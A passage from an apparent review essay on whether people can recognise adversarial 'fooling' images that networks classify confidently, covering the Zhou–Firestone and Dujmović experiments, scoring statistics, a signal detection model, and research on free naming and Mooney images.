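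Firestone also complained about an object image that the network labels a "lesser panda". People rarely chose that label, perhaps because they did not know what a lesser panda is. ImageNet also lists the name "red panda", and the image has a red patch in the middle. Firestone predicted that agreement would have been above chance if the label had been "red panda".

The critics gave three answers. First, people also did badly on images labelled "cheetah", "golden retriever", "stopwatch" and "soccer ball", which are all familiar things. Second, people surely know what a panda is, which should be enough to tell one from a centipede or a stopwatch. Third, if the word "red" did raise agreement because of a red patch, people would be making guided guesses by colour, as the critics claim. The third answer is the strongest. The second is weaker because the familiar panda is black and white, so knowing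 about pandas could mislead people. Neither side tested the name "red panda" in this exchange, but even if Firestone is right that it would raise agreement, that result would support the critics' explanation more than his.

### New static images and the limits of eyesight

For Experiment 4, Dujmović and colleagues made their own fooling images. Using a version of Goodfellow and colleagues' method, they repeatedly adjusted random pixels until a network gave the chosen label more than 99% confidence. Some images targeted AlexNet and others ResNet-18, a newer network. On each trial, people saw three of these images beside five photographs of a class, and had to pick the image that contained an object of that class.

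Agreement was at chance for both networks, and no single image had agreement significantly above chance. People had beaten chance with the evolved static images in the 2019 paper, but they evidently found no useful cues in the new ones.

Firestone considered this the paper's most interesting contribution and agreed that it "really does show chance-level classification". But he objected to a line in the draft abstract about how "easy" it was to generate images with no agreement, because people had beaten chance in several of the other experiments. The authors explained that the line referred to Experiment 4, the only one for which they had made the images themselves, and changed it to say that "well-known methods" can produce such images.

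He still disputed what the result means, arguing that people may have failed because they could not see the relevant details. Zhou and Firestone had already argued that eyes and screens might hide the changes in images like the altered panda, whereas a network receives the exact value of every pixel. For example, a field of static might contain a faint pattern of robin-like features. Even a person with the same idea of a robin as the network would fail to recognise it if the pattern was too faint to see. That failure would be due to the eye or the monitor, and would not show how people classify what they do see.

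Firestone thought this could also explain Experiment 4. In support, he cited *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, in which Elsayed, Shankar, Cheung and colleagues (2018) matched the early stages of human vision when making their adversarial images and found that the images influenced people's answers when shown briefly. He took this as a sign that attacks become easier to decipher when they allow for how the eye works.

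Dujmović and colleagues had two replies to the acuity explanation. First, a single procedure produced both the images that people could match and the images that they could not, and it would be odd if the network relied on invisible features only in the images where people failed. Second, some attacks make obvious changes, such as altering the colours of a picture or turning an object to an unusual angle. People see these changes but ignore them when naming the object, while networks often get it wrong.

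The point about a single procedure is persuasive for the patterned images in Experiment 2, and Firestone himself accepted that poor eyesight doesn't explain results with patterned images. It does not apply to Experiment 4, where the critics used a different procedure and people failed on every image. The attacks with changed colours and angles show that networks can misidentify things that people see clearly. That is good evidence of a difference between people and networks, but it doesn't explain why people found nothing in the static. People can easily see the static itself, but the part that makes it a "robin" for the network could still be too faint for them, and Experiment 4 cannot rule that out.

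### Images that fool many networks

The reviewers also pointed out that adversarial images often fail to transfer from one network to another, and nobody concludes from this that the two networks work in fundamentally different ways. They asked why anyone should draw that conclusion when the images fail to transfer to people. The critics agreed that they needed a stronger test and added Experiment 5.

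They started from 10,000 images produced by the procedure of Nguyen and colleagues, and kept 20 that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. They also chose the foils more carefully this time. A separate group of 20 people suggested three labels for each image, and the researchers picked the competitive foils from ImageNet using those suggestions as a guide. This partly answers the complaint about double-dipping, although the researchers still made the final choice.

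People again did much better than chance with random foils, but slightly but significantly worse than chance with competitive foils. Two networks picked at random gave an image the same label more than 90% of the time, whereas a network and a person seldom agreed. The critics put the probability of a network and a person agreeing at about 10%, which is hard to reconcile with a score only slightly below 25%. People agreed with each other more often than with the networks, which suggests that they see similar things in these pictures, but not the things that the networks respond to. People also agreed with the networks about as often as in Experiment 1, where the critics had not selected images for fooling many networks.

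This result bears on Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture, which predicts that images like these will tend to look like their target class to people. Nguyen had a similar intuition, that people can decipher robust and transferable images "very well", and wrote to Zhou and Firestone that their paper had strengthened it. People did find the machine's label a better match than three random foils drawn from the rest of the set, which gives the conjecture some support. But when the foils were competitive, people preferred other labels even when the networks were almost unanimous, and this counts against any stronger version of the conjecture.

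Dujmović's selection of the 20 images favours the critics, because he first removed any that he judged to be plain examples of their class. This makes sense for a study of adversarial images, but the removed images are the kind the conjecture predicts. The experiment therefore shows that some transferable images do not look like their labels to people, but it can't show how common such images are.

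Firestone's published review does not discuss this experiment, because the researchers added it afterwards.

### How far the two sides disagree about guessing

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. They think the networks often rely on features that happen to correlate with a class in the training photographs but that people ignore. As an extreme case, they cite an experiment in which researchers added a single pixel to the training pictures to indicate the class, and the networks learned to classify by that pixel alone. They limit their conclusion to current networks, and allow that more realistic training or a different design might bring networks closer to people.

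Firestone objected that he and Zhou had thought all along that people were making guided guesses. He pointed to the remark in the 2019 paper that people might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" by colour alone. He wrote that both sides believe participants "are making educated guesses".

Dujmović and colleagues rejected this. The remark about bagels introduces the second-choice experiment, from which Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate more than superficial likenesses. The critics read the 2019 paper correctly on this point. Both sides can describe the participants as guessing, but Zhou and Firestone thought the clues were specific enough to separate a bagel from a pretzel, while the critics think they usually only narrow the choice to a group of labels.

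## How the number of options changes the score

In Experiment 3a of the 2019 paper, people matched 48 fooling images to a list of 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who chose the machine's label at above-chance rates, which was 88%. Dujmović and colleagues reported the share of trials on which people agreed with the machine, which was about 10%. Both figures are correct and come from the same answers.

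### How 10% agreement becomes 88% of people

Someone who picks at random from 48 labels should match the machine on about one image out of 48. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted participants with two or more matches as above chance. They also counted half of those with exactly one match, which is chance level. This gave 142 of the 161 participants, or 88%.

The count doesn't reflect how far above chance each person was, so someone with two matches counts the same as someone with 48. None of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on even half the images. On average they matched it on about five, or 10%, which is the figure Dujmović and colleagues prefer to report.

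To show how easily people can qualify under this count, the critics worked out what would happen if every participant wore a blindfold. The chance of exactly k matches in 48 blind guesses is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ,

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images are the matches. About 36.4% of the guessers would have no matches, 37.2% would have one, and the remaining 26.4% would have two or more. Adding half of those with one match gives 26.4% + 18.6% = 45%. So 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the machine.

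Firestone replied in his review that this makes the result more impressive, because a reader would probably assume that guessing puts 50% of people above chance, and 88% is further from 45% than from 50%. He is right, and the blindfold calculation is no reason to doubt that people beat chance, but it does mean that 88% has to be compared with 45% and not with zero.

A more serious weakness is that nearly all participants can score above chance even when their agreement with the machine is low. If every participant had a 10% chance of matching the machine on each image, the same formula would put about 98% of them above chance. The real figure was lower, presumably because some participants did little better than guessing.

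A few easy images can also produce a high count. If everyone recognised the chain-link fence and guessed blindly on the other 47 images, each person would start with one match and need only one lucky guess to score above chance. About 81% of people would do so, although mean agreement would be only 4%. The 88% alone could not rule this out, but agreement was above chance for 79% of the images, so this is not what happened.

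The share of people who score above chance also depends on how many images each person sees. If everyone had a 55% probability of agreeing with the machine on each two-way choice, about 76% of them would score above chance after 48 trials and 99.9% after 1,000. Participants in the 2019 experiments had between 8 and 100 trials each, so the shares of people above chance cannot be compared directly across experiments.

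### The diet analogy

Zhou and Firestone counted the people who beat chance because, they noted, raw agreement depends on things like attention, motivation and how long someone studies the picture. A bored participant may match fewer images than an eager one even if both see the same things in them. Counting people reduces the influence of such differences, because a bored participant who still beats chance counts as much as an eager one.

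In his review, Firestone defended the count with an analogy. Suppose somebody claims that a diet is "totally" ineffective, as Nguyen and colleagues had called some images "totally unrecognizable". A sceptic could put a group of people on the diet and measure their average weight loss, or count how many lost any weight. An average loss of 10% might come from a few people who lost a great deal while most gained a little. But if 95% of the dieters lost weight, it would be hard to call the diet totally ineffective, even if each person lost only a pound. Firestone accepted that the count does not measure *how much* weight anyone lost. He thought both methods were valid and that using both would be best.

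Dujmović and colleagues had called the count "statistically unsound" in their draft, but they removed the phrase after all three reviewers wanted the language toned down. In the revised paper, they say that the two measures answer different questions. Counting people is a reasonable way to test whether agreement is above chance, but it can be misleading about how much agreement there is.

They were especially worried about the phrase "surprisingly universal agreement", which Zhou and Firestone had used for the 98% of people above chance in Experiment 1. The figure means that 98% of people chose the machine's label more often than a random alternative, doing so on 74% of trials on average. A reader could wrongly take it to mean that 98 out of 100 people shown an image would give it the machine's label.

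Firestone's analogy is a good argument against the word "totally", but it also shows what is wrong with "universal agreement". If 98% of dieters had each lost a pound, nobody would call the diet a universal success. Mean agreement is the more useful measure of how alike people and networks are, because the amount of agreement matters more than the number of people who show any.

### Saunders's reanalysis

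*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post by Saunders, counts people more strictly. Someone who matches the machine on 25 of 48 images in a two-way choice is above chance, but a guesser could easily do the same. Saunders therefore calculated a confidence interval around each person's score, meaning a range of underlying agreement rates compatible with it. He counted a person only if the whole interval was above chance.

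The table gives the results for the six experiments where the post includes a figure for people. The last column is the number of matches a participant needed to qualify, which follows from the width of the intervals.

| Experiment | People above chance by any margin | People above chance by confidence interval | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random foils | 98% | 81.2% | 32 of 48 |
| 2, machine's second choice as foil | 91% | 31.3% | 32 of 48 |
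| 3a, all 48 labels | 88% | 47.4% | 4 of 48 |
| 4, static images | 81% | 8.4% | 5 of 8 |
| 5, perturbed digits | 89% | 15.1% | 21 of 100 |
| 7, rendered objects | 83% | 16.3% | 37 of 53 |

Failing this test does not show that a person was guessing, even in Experiment 4, where the drop is especially large and which Saunders calls "exceptionally troubling" for the original interpretation. Guessers in that experiment would average one match out of eight, so a participant with three matches would do three times as well as chance and still fail. Well under 1% of guessers would get five matches, so 8.4% is a sign that some people were doing more than guessing. Firestone makes the same point about dieters, whose weight loss as a group can be convincing even if no single person's loss is statistically significant.

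By the stricter count, more people pass in Experiment 3a than in Experiment 2, although mean agreement was 10% in Experiment 3a and 62% in Experiment 2. Experiment 3a had 48 labels, so blind guessing produces very few matches, and four are enough to distinguish a person's score from guessing.

Two details of the code lower the figures for people. The post describes its intervals as 95% intervals, but the code uses 99% for Experiments 4 to 7, so people need more matches to pass. With 95% intervals, four matches out of eight would have been enough in Experiment 4. Except in that experiment, the code also keeps the people whom Zhou and Firestone excluded for clicking too fast. In their draft, the critics ran a similar test on the 161 people who remained in Experiment 3a after the exclusions, and 57.76% passed, compared with Saunders's 47.4%. The fast clickers probably account for the difference.

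Saunders's figures for images are more informative than those for people, because each image had well over 100 answers. The share of images with agreement reliably above chance was 85.4% in Experiment 1, 54.2% in Experiment 2, 60.4% in Experiment 3a and 75% in Experiment 4. In Experiment 7 it was 44.3%, compared with the 78% that Zhou and Firestone reported. By this stricter standard, people still got some useful information from most of the fooling images, but from fewer than half of the rendered objects.

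The post goes too far in concluding, from the many "8" answers to the perturbed digits, that most people "just classified everything as an 8" and that Zhou and Firestone's interpretation of this experiment is plainly wrong. If people had answered "8" every time, agreement would have been above chance only for digits that the machine had labelled "8", but Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement for 73% of the images.

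Saunders explains the above-chance agreement by saying that people rarely chose the remaining digits. But this means that, apart from "8", people tended to prefer the machine's label to the other wrong answers, which is a weak form of agreement. Still, the preference for "8" makes it very misleading to say that 89% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance, because most participants' usual answer was unrelated to the machine's label.

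### One signal, three scores

People agreed with the machine on 74% of trials with two options, about 50% with four and about 10% with 48. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model choices based on uncertain impressions, offers a way to check whether this drop reflects a loss of ability. Neither side in the dispute made the following calculation, which applies a standard model to their published figures.

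In the model, a viewer gives each label on the list a score for how well it fits the picture, then picks the label with the highest score. The scores vary randomly from trial to trial, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Foils score 0 on average and the machine's label scores d′ ("d-prime"), so d′ measures how much better the machine's label fits than a typical foil. If d′ is 0, the viewer is guessing.

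With two options, the viewer agrees with the machine whenever its label outscores the single foil. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2, so

d′ = √2 × z(0.74) ≈ 1.414 × 0.643 ≈ 0.91,

where z(0.74) is the point on a standard bell curve with 74% of the area below it. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, give the same value.

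With m options, the machine's label has to beat all m − 1 foils at once. If its score on a given trial is x, the chance that one foil scores lower is Φ(x), the area of the bell curve below x. The chance that every foil scores lower is Φ(x) multiplied by itself m − 1 times. Averaging over all the scores that the machine's label might get gives the expected agreement:

P(m) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx,

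where φ is the height of the bell curve. The integral has no simple solution for long lists, but a computer can evaluate it easily. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, also published a shortcut that is accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. For four options it is Φ((d′ − 0.839) / 1.255), which gives 52.3% when d′ is 0.91.

| Options | Chance level | Predicted agreement | Predicted agreement divided by chance | Observed agreement |
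|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 74% (used to set d′) | 1.5 | 74% |
| 4 | 25% | 52.3% | 2.1 | 49.8% |
| 48 | 2.1% | 11.6% | 5.6 | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13 | Not tested |

The predictions for 4 and 48 options are close to what the researchers observed with random foils and with the full list of 48 labels. The score falls because a longer list has more foils that can beat the machine's label, even though the picture gives the viewer as much information as before. If a single foil beats the machine's label 26% of the time, then on a typical trial about 12 of 47 foils will beat it, and the viewer will usually choose one of those.

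The same weak signal can therefore look like strong agreement or almost none. A d′ of about 0.9 is compatible with 74% agreement, with people doing five times better than chance with 48 labels, and with people disagreeing with the machine nine times out of ten. A writer can report either of the first two results to stress the likeness between people and machines, or the third to stress the difference. For comparison, picking the right label from 1,000 options 99% of the time would require a d′ of about 5.7.

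A score of about 10% in Experiment 3a is roughly what one would expect from the 74% in Experiment 1. Experiment 3a therefore adds little new evidence of agreement, although Zhou and Firestone presented it as a much harder test that people still passed. Its low percentage, which the critics concentrated on, is also not evidence that people saw any less in the images than Experiment 1 had suggested.

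### Where the model fails

The model assumes that all foils are equally poor matches. Hacker and Ratcliff state that the foils' scores must be independent and identically distributed. Competitive foils violate this assumption because the researchers chose them to fit the picture. With four options and competitive foils, agreement was 28.5%, far below the predicted 52.3%.

The model still provides a common scale here, because d′ can measure how far the machine's label stands out from the particular foils on offer. In the 2019 paper, replacing random foils with the network's second choice lowered d′ by a little over half, from 0.91 to about 0.42. In the critics' experiment, competitive foils lowered it by more than four-fifths, from about 0.83 to 0.13. So the critics' foils were much harder to reject, even after allowing for the different number of options. Dujmović and colleagues wrote in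 their 2019 conference paper that agreement can range from well below to well above chance, depending on choices such as which labels people see.

The model also assumes that a single d′ applies to every image, although the images differ widely. Suppose people chose the machine's label 98% of the time for half the images and guessed on the other half. Agreement in a two-way choice would still be 74%, but the model would predict about 38% agreement with 48 options instead of 12%. Differences between images should therefore raise agreement with 48 labels above 11.6%, yet it was slightly lower. Perhaps people missed the machine's label because they did not read the whole list, as Firestone suspected, or several of the 48 labels fitted the same picture. The four-option result comes from different participants and only ten of the images. The close match between prediction and observation is probably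 partly luck, and the predicted 1.3% for 1,000 options is only a rough estimate.

The calculation can't be extended to free naming by treating the task as a choice from every word a person knows. The model assumes that the viewer compares the picture with every option, but someone without a list must first retrieve a name from memory. A viewer may never think of "projector", even if it might seem to fit well once somebody suggests it. But a viewer who recognises a chain-link fence can name it immediately, without considering thousands of alternatives.

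## Whether people can name the target class with no list

People probably cannot name the target class of most fooling images without a list of labels. This is an inference, because neither Zhou and Firestone nor Dujmović and colleagues ran a free-naming test. A brief search up to late 2026 found no study in which people named fooling or perturbed images in their own words, though it could easily have missed one.

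The two sides roughly agree that people would struggle to name the target class without a list. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could easily find it without some idea of the options, and Dujmović and colleagues think that people cannot single out one category in these pictures. But nobody has measured how often people would fail, or what they would say instead.

### What the forced-choice results imply

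People who can name an image unaided can normally also find its label in a list, so the share of trials on which they pick the machine's label is a rough upper limit on how often they could name it without the list. In the "What is this?" task with 48 labels, people picked the machine's label on 9.96% of trials, and some of those choices may not have come from recognition.

Some of those choices must have been lucky. Suppose that people recognise the target class on a share r of trials and guess blindly on the rest. Then

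r + (1 − r) / 48 = 0.0996,

which gives an r of about 8%. If people also ruled out labels that clearly didn't fit, as the critics believe, r would be lower still.

A few images are far above this average. More than half of the participants chose "chain-link fence" for the image with that label, so that image alone accounts for at least one of the ten percentage points. People would very likely call it a fence without a list.

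The ten images that Dujmović and colleagues used in their first experiment allow a second estimate. In their reply to the reviewers, they report that mean agreement on these images had been 7.87% in the "What is this?" task, or about 6% after the same correction for blind guessing. Their own participants chose among four labels, so the last term in the equation becomes (1 − r) / 4. When the foils were competitive, agreement was 28.5%, so r is about 5%.

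With random foils, agreement on the same ten images was 49.8%, and the same calculation gives 33%. But the choice of foils cannot change how many people would have recognised the picture before reading the labels, so most of that 33% must come from something else, such as ruling out labels of the wrong colour.

The value of r could also be higher than 5%. Competitive foils may tempt people who recognise nothing, so that they choose the machine's label less than 25% of the time. If they chose it on only 20% of trials, r would be about 11%. These estimates come from different groups of people and a very simple model, but they all suggest that roughly one person in ten, or fewer, would name the target class of a typical patterned fooling image.

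The closest either side came to testing free naming was a preliminary study by the critics, Dujmović and colleagues, in which 20 people suggested labels for the images that fool many networks. The researchers collected up to 1,200 names but did not report how often anyone wrote the machine's label. Readers can't infer this from the competitive foils based on those names either, because the researchers avoided any that overlapped in meaning with the target class.

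In the later test with these foils, people chose the machine's label slightly less often than they would by chance, so the names people think of themselves seem to suit these pictures at least as well as the machine's label does. But the critics had already removed images that plainly showed their class, which would have been the easiest to name.

People seem less likely to be able to name the target class of static images. When Dujmović and colleagues made new ones, people could not match them to their classes even when shown the label and five photographs, which is more help than they would have with no list.

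People asked what a perturbed image shows will name the original object, so an experimenter would need a different question, such as whether the picture shows anything else. The photographs with a noisy patch in one corner would suit this question best, since some of the patches look like miniature objects.

### Experiments in which people did name images freely

People can name the object in some very poor images without a list. In the best-known demonstration, Ullman, Assif and colleagues looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still recognise (*Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, 2016).

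They began with a picture of an object and made slightly reduced versions of it by cropping it or lowering its resolution. Participants typed what they saw. If more than half of them could still identify the object in a version, the researchers reduced that version again. They stopped at a version that people could recognise but whose five reduced versions all fell below 50%. They called this a minimal recognisable configuration, or MIRC.

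The experiment needed many participants, because anyone who had seen a larger piece of the same object would already know the answer. Ullman's teaching slides on the work, *Minimal Images Class*, report over 15,000 participants and an average of 16.9 MIRCs per object class.

Recognition fell abruptly. In one of Ullman's examples, 93% of people recognised a fragment and 3% recognised a version that looks almost the same. In another pair, the rates were 79% and 0%. The average drop across the fragments, which the researchers called the recognition gap, was 71 percentage points for people and 14 for the computer vision systems tested on the same fragments. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that these systems lacked.

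Later work has weakened that comparison with machines. Ullman and colleagues had chosen the fragments at the point where people begin to fail, and a machine need not begin to fail at the same point. Other researchers searched for the fragments at which a network's recognition fails. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a further test that let a machine select its own fragments, as people had. Under these fairer conditions, the earlier difference between people and machines did not hold.

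The human results do not depend on that comparison. They show that a lack of detail cannot fully explain why people fail to name fooling images, since people can name a tiny, blurred scrap of a photograph if it contains the right arrangement of parts. They also suggest that some features of a class may be of little use for naming without the others. A fragment that 3% of people recognise contains nearly everything in a similar fragment that 93% recognise. The "starfish" fooling image has the right colours, but it may lack the arrangement that would make people think of the word.

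If fooling images work in the same way, free-naming scores should be very uneven, with most people naming a few images, such as the chain-link fence, and hardly anyone naming the others. This is only an analogy, because every fragment came from a photograph of a real object, whereas the fooling images began as random patterns or formulas.

Scores were also very uneven in a study of Mooney images, which are black-and-white pictures with so little detail that many people see only blotches at first. For *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, researchers placed pictures of common animals and objects on patterned backgrounds, blurred them and turned every pixel either black or white. Ninety people each typed what they saw in some of the 71 images, and about 24 people named each image. Accuracy per image ranged from 0% to 95%, and was above 33% for 41 of the 71 without a list of possible answers.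 By contrast, most people agreed with the machine on only one of the 48 fooling images, even though they had a list.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and colleagues (2023) adjusted an image until a chosen stage of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a real photograph. When they matched a late stage, people often found the image completely unrecognisable. Changes to the networks made the images easier to recognise but did not remove the difference between people and networks.

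Participants in this experiment had to choose one of 16 categories, so it did not test free naming. However, the ceiling argument also applies here, because people who cannot pick "bear" out of 16 options are unlikely to think of it unprompted.

### How to score free names

When people name an image freely, the experimenter has to decide which names count as matching the machine's label, and a careless rule could produce almost any score. A forced choice avoids this problem because each answer either matches the label or doesn't.

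Synonyms are the easiest problem. ImageNet lists several names for many of its classes, such as "sunglasses, dark glasses, shades", and any of these should count. *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and networks recognise drawings, asked 480 participants to type one word for each picture, as if looking up the object in a dictionary, and accepted either the category's name or a synonym. The one-word limit would not suit fooling images, because many ImageNet labels, including "chain-link fence" and "remote control", need more than one word.

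Broader terms are harder to deal with. Many people who see a robin will just say "bird". A strict rule would mark this wrong, although the viewer has seen most of what there is to see. A lenient rule would give it the same credit as "robin", and might then have to accept "animal" as well. One solution is to give credit according to how far a name narrows down the network's 1,000 classes. If a correct name covers n of them, its credit could be

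log(1,000 / n) / log(1,000).

"Robin" covers one class and scores 1. If "bird" covers about 50 classes, it scores 0.43, and if "animal" covers about 400, it scores 0.13. "Thing" covers every class and scores 0. Other formulas are possible, but the experimenter would need to choose one before seeing the answers. The people who judge doubtful cases, such as "wire mesh" for the chain-link fence, should not know which image each name came from.

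Unfamiliar labels can make people seem worse at recognising fooling images than they are. Few people would write "lesser panda" even for a clear photograph of one. To account for this, experimenters can have another group name ordinary photographs of the same classes. If 60% of people can name the class from a photograph and 6% can name it from the fooling image, the fooling image is named a tenth as often as the photograph. If only 5% can name the photograph, the experimenter should drop that class from the test.

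*Drawings of THINGS*, a large study of how well people recognise drawings, also collected answers for photographs of the same objects. People answered by searching a drop-down menu of 1,854 labels, a compromise between free naming and choosing from a short list. A similar menu could work for all 1,000 ImageNet labels, because viewers would think of a name first and then look it up.

But a menu can also suggest labels that people wouldn't have thought of themselves. The researchers flagged participants who, on five or more trials, typed a single letter and took one of the top suggestions. A viewer who thinks of a word that isn't in the menu has to choose another, which makes the task a forced choice again.

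The last problem is estimating the chance level. An experimenter can score the names people gave for each image, then shuffle the sets of names among the images and score them again. The average score over several thousand shuffles estimates the chance level. If hardly any shuffles score as high as the real answers, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose that 10% of people write "bird" for every one of 48 images (the numbers are invented). Under a lenient rule that accepts "bird" for "robin", the image labelled "robin" would have a naming score of 10%. The score would still be 10% after shuffling, so it would reflect only the habit of writing "bird". Now suppose that 12% of people write "volcano" for the image with the orange curve and nobody writes it for any other. Shuffling would match those answers to the right image only one time in 48, so the chance level would be 0.25%.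 The 12% would then be evidence that something in the picture suggests a volcano.

Naming the target class correctly would not prove that people recognised the object, since they could have guessed from the orange curve alone. Free naming makes such guesses much less likely to succeed but doesn't prevent them, so an experimenter also needs to know how sure people were.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

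After the free naming, the researchers in the Mooney study took the 30 images that at most a third of people had named correctly and showed them to 40 new people, who chose from a list of 15 names. An experiment on fooling images could adapt this design by giving both tasks to the same people, which would let researchers look separately at those who failed to name the class.

It might run as follows:

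- Each of 200 participants sees 40 fooling images, which a program draws at random from those that Nguyen and colleagues' procedure produces. Nobody removes the ones that plainly show their class.
- For each image, participants type what it shows or write "nothing", and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They can also say that they recognise the object but can't think of its name.
- Once they have named all 40, they see the images again with four labels each and must choose one. For half of the images the three foils are random, and for the other half they are competitive.
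- Another 200 people do only the four-way choice, as a check on whether naming an image first changes what people choose later.

Participants have to name all the images before they see any labels. Zhou and Firestone took their random foils from the labels of other images in the set, so a participant who saw the lists from the start would soon learn many of the target classes.

If the experimenter used the most popular free names as the competitive foils, the machine's label would face the strongest possible rivals and could lose even if it fitted quite well. It would be fairer to give a separate group a short written description of the image's obvious features, such as "one thick, glowing orange curve", and ask which ImageNet classes have them. The foils would then match those features, but because this group never sees the picture, its choices wouldn't be influenced by how well each label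 suits the whole image. This would also answer the complaint about double-dipping.

The important results are the choices of people who had failed to name the target class. The table shows what three accounts predict for these choices. In the first, people either recognise the class or guess blindly. Neither side believes this, but it is a useful baseline. The second follows from Zhou and Firestone's claim that people can appreciate "deeper features" once they have the label. The third is the critics' account.

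| Result | Recognition or blind guessing | Deeper features | Guided guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free naming of the target class | Often enough to explain the scores with a list | Rare for most images | Rare, except where the image plainly shows its class |
| Confidence in correct names | High | Mixed | Mostly low |
| Agreement with random foils, among people who failed to name the class | About 25% | Well above 25% | Well above 25% |
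| Agreement with competitive foils, among the same people | About 25% | Clearly above 25% | Close to 25% |

For the baseline account to explain 50% agreement with random foils, about a third of people would have to name a typical image without a list, which the existing data make very unlikely. The other two accounts make similar predictions in every row but the last. If people who could not name the volcano still preferred "volcano" to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", they would be seeing something more specific than an orange curve. If they chose all four labels equally often, they were probably relying only on the curve.

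Some people may recognise an object but be unable to think of its name. They would fail to name the class but then choose its label easily, which would look like support for Zhou and Firestone. Participants can therefore report that they are missing a name, and the analysis should treat those who do separately.

With 200 people and 40 images, each type of foil would get about 4,000 choices. That would be enough to estimate mean agreement to within roughly 1.5 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely after allowing for differences between people and between images. In the critics' experiment, agreement with competitive foils was 3.5 points above chance, and nobody knows whether this came from a few people who recognised the class or from a slight preference among many who didn't. If the guided-guessing account is right, most of the 3.5 points would disappear once the analysis left out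 everyone who had already named the class.

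## What knowing the label does to seeing

Someone who cannot name the image with the glowing orange curve may still pick "volcano" from a list of labels. They may only be choosing the label that fits best, or the word may change what they see, so that the curve now looks like lava. Neither side in the dispute over fooling images tested which of these happens, but psychologists have studied the same question with other pictures that are hard to make out.

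### Two-tone images

A picture loses all its texture and many of its edges when every pixel is turned black or white to make a two-tone image, or Mooney image. *MooneyMaker*, a 2026 paper on software for making such images, explains that viewers also struggle to tell whether a remaining edge is the outline of an object or only a shadow. Once viewers see the original picture or are told what to look for, they may recognise a leopard or a trumpet in what had looked like blotches, although the image has not changed.

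Even a vague hint can help. In one part of *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, 20 people saw 15 hard two-tone images, each with a broad category such as "musical instrument", and typed what they saw. They named the objects correctly more often than people without a hint, and people who chose from a list of 15 specific names did better still. But these scores reflect both better seeing and better guessing, because someone who reads "musical instrument" can type "trumpet" without seeing one and will sometimes be right.

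Asking people to name the object after they have seen the original has the same weakness, because by then they know the answer. In *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, 18 people saw 33 two-tone images repeatedly, before and after seeing the original pictures. They pressed a button to report whether they recognised each image, and later said what it showed. The researchers also paired six other images with pictures of something else, to check whether repetition alone made people report recognition. This control is useful, but it doesn't stop people from repeating a name they have just learned.

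However, knowing the label is not always enough to see the object. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* reports that the ability to use prior knowledge to reorganise a picture develops late, so a young child can presumably know that the blotches contain a leopard and still not see it.

### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose people look at 200 very blurred pictures, half of which contain a robin, and say "yes" whenever they think they see one. A "yes" is a hit if the picture contains a robin and a false alarm if it doesn't. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways in which hearing the word "robin" first could raise the number of hits from 50 to 69.

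| Condition | Hits out of 100 | False alarms out of 100 | Correct answers overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 50 | 16 | 67% | 0.99 |
| The name makes people readier to say "yes" | 69 | 31 | 69% | 0.99 |
| The name helps people tell robins from blur | 69 | 16 | 76.5% | 1.49 |

For a yes-or-no task,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z is the same conversion to a bell curve as in the calculations for forced choice. In the second row, people say "yes" more often whether or not there is a robin. Their *response bias* has changed, but d′, which measures their *sensitivity*, has not. An experimenter who counted only hits could not distinguish this from the real improvement in the third row.

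A rise in d′ means that people are not just more willing to give the named answer, but it does not prove that the picture looks different to them. A person who has heard "robin" may know to check for a red patch, or may remember the picture better when answering, and either would raise d′.

### Tests where the answer is not the name

One way round this problem is to test something that the object's name doesn't give away. Teufel, Dakin and Fletcher (2018), in *Prior object-knowledge sharpens properties of early visual feature-detectors*, measured how well people could detect a faint edge on top of a two-tone image. They placed each edge where the original photograph had a contour that the two-tone version had lost. On every trial, a small grey patch appeared twice at the same spot, and the observer had to say which of the two contained the edge. Since exactly one always did, being readier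 to say "yes" couldn't improve anyone's score.

After twelve observers studied the photographs, the contrast they needed to detect an edge along the missing contour fell by about 21%. They did not improve with edges in the same places but at right angles to the contour, so practice and closer attention to those places cannot explain the result. In a second experiment, 13 new observers judged which of two edges was tilted further clockwise. After they studied the photographs, the smallest difference they could detect fell by about 26% for edges along the contour but did not improve for edges at right angles to it. They showed no sign of a bias towards either answer.

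The groups were small, but this is good evidence that knowing the object improves people's sensitivity to details that belong to it. But the observers gained that knowledge from photographs, so the result doesn't show that a word could do the same.

*Effects of meaningfulness on perception* comes closer to testing the effect of words. One group of students saw ten two-tone images with instructions such as "Please look for CAKE", and another group saw the same images without names. Both groups then judged whether pairs of images were identical or differed in any way, such as the position of the cake. When both images stayed on the screen, the students who had been told the names answered faster. In a second experiment, with 32 new students, the images appeared briefly one after the other, and those who had been told the names were more accurate.

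These students could not tell from the word "cake" whether two pictures of a cake were identical, so they were not just guessing from a shorter list. But a name can help someone remember the first picture while waiting for the second, at least when the two show different objects. The researchers also analysed accuracy rather than d′. Two-thirds of the pairs were different, so answering "different" more readily could have raised accuracy, although it isn't obvious why learning the names would lead students to do that.

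### Hearing the name of a hidden picture

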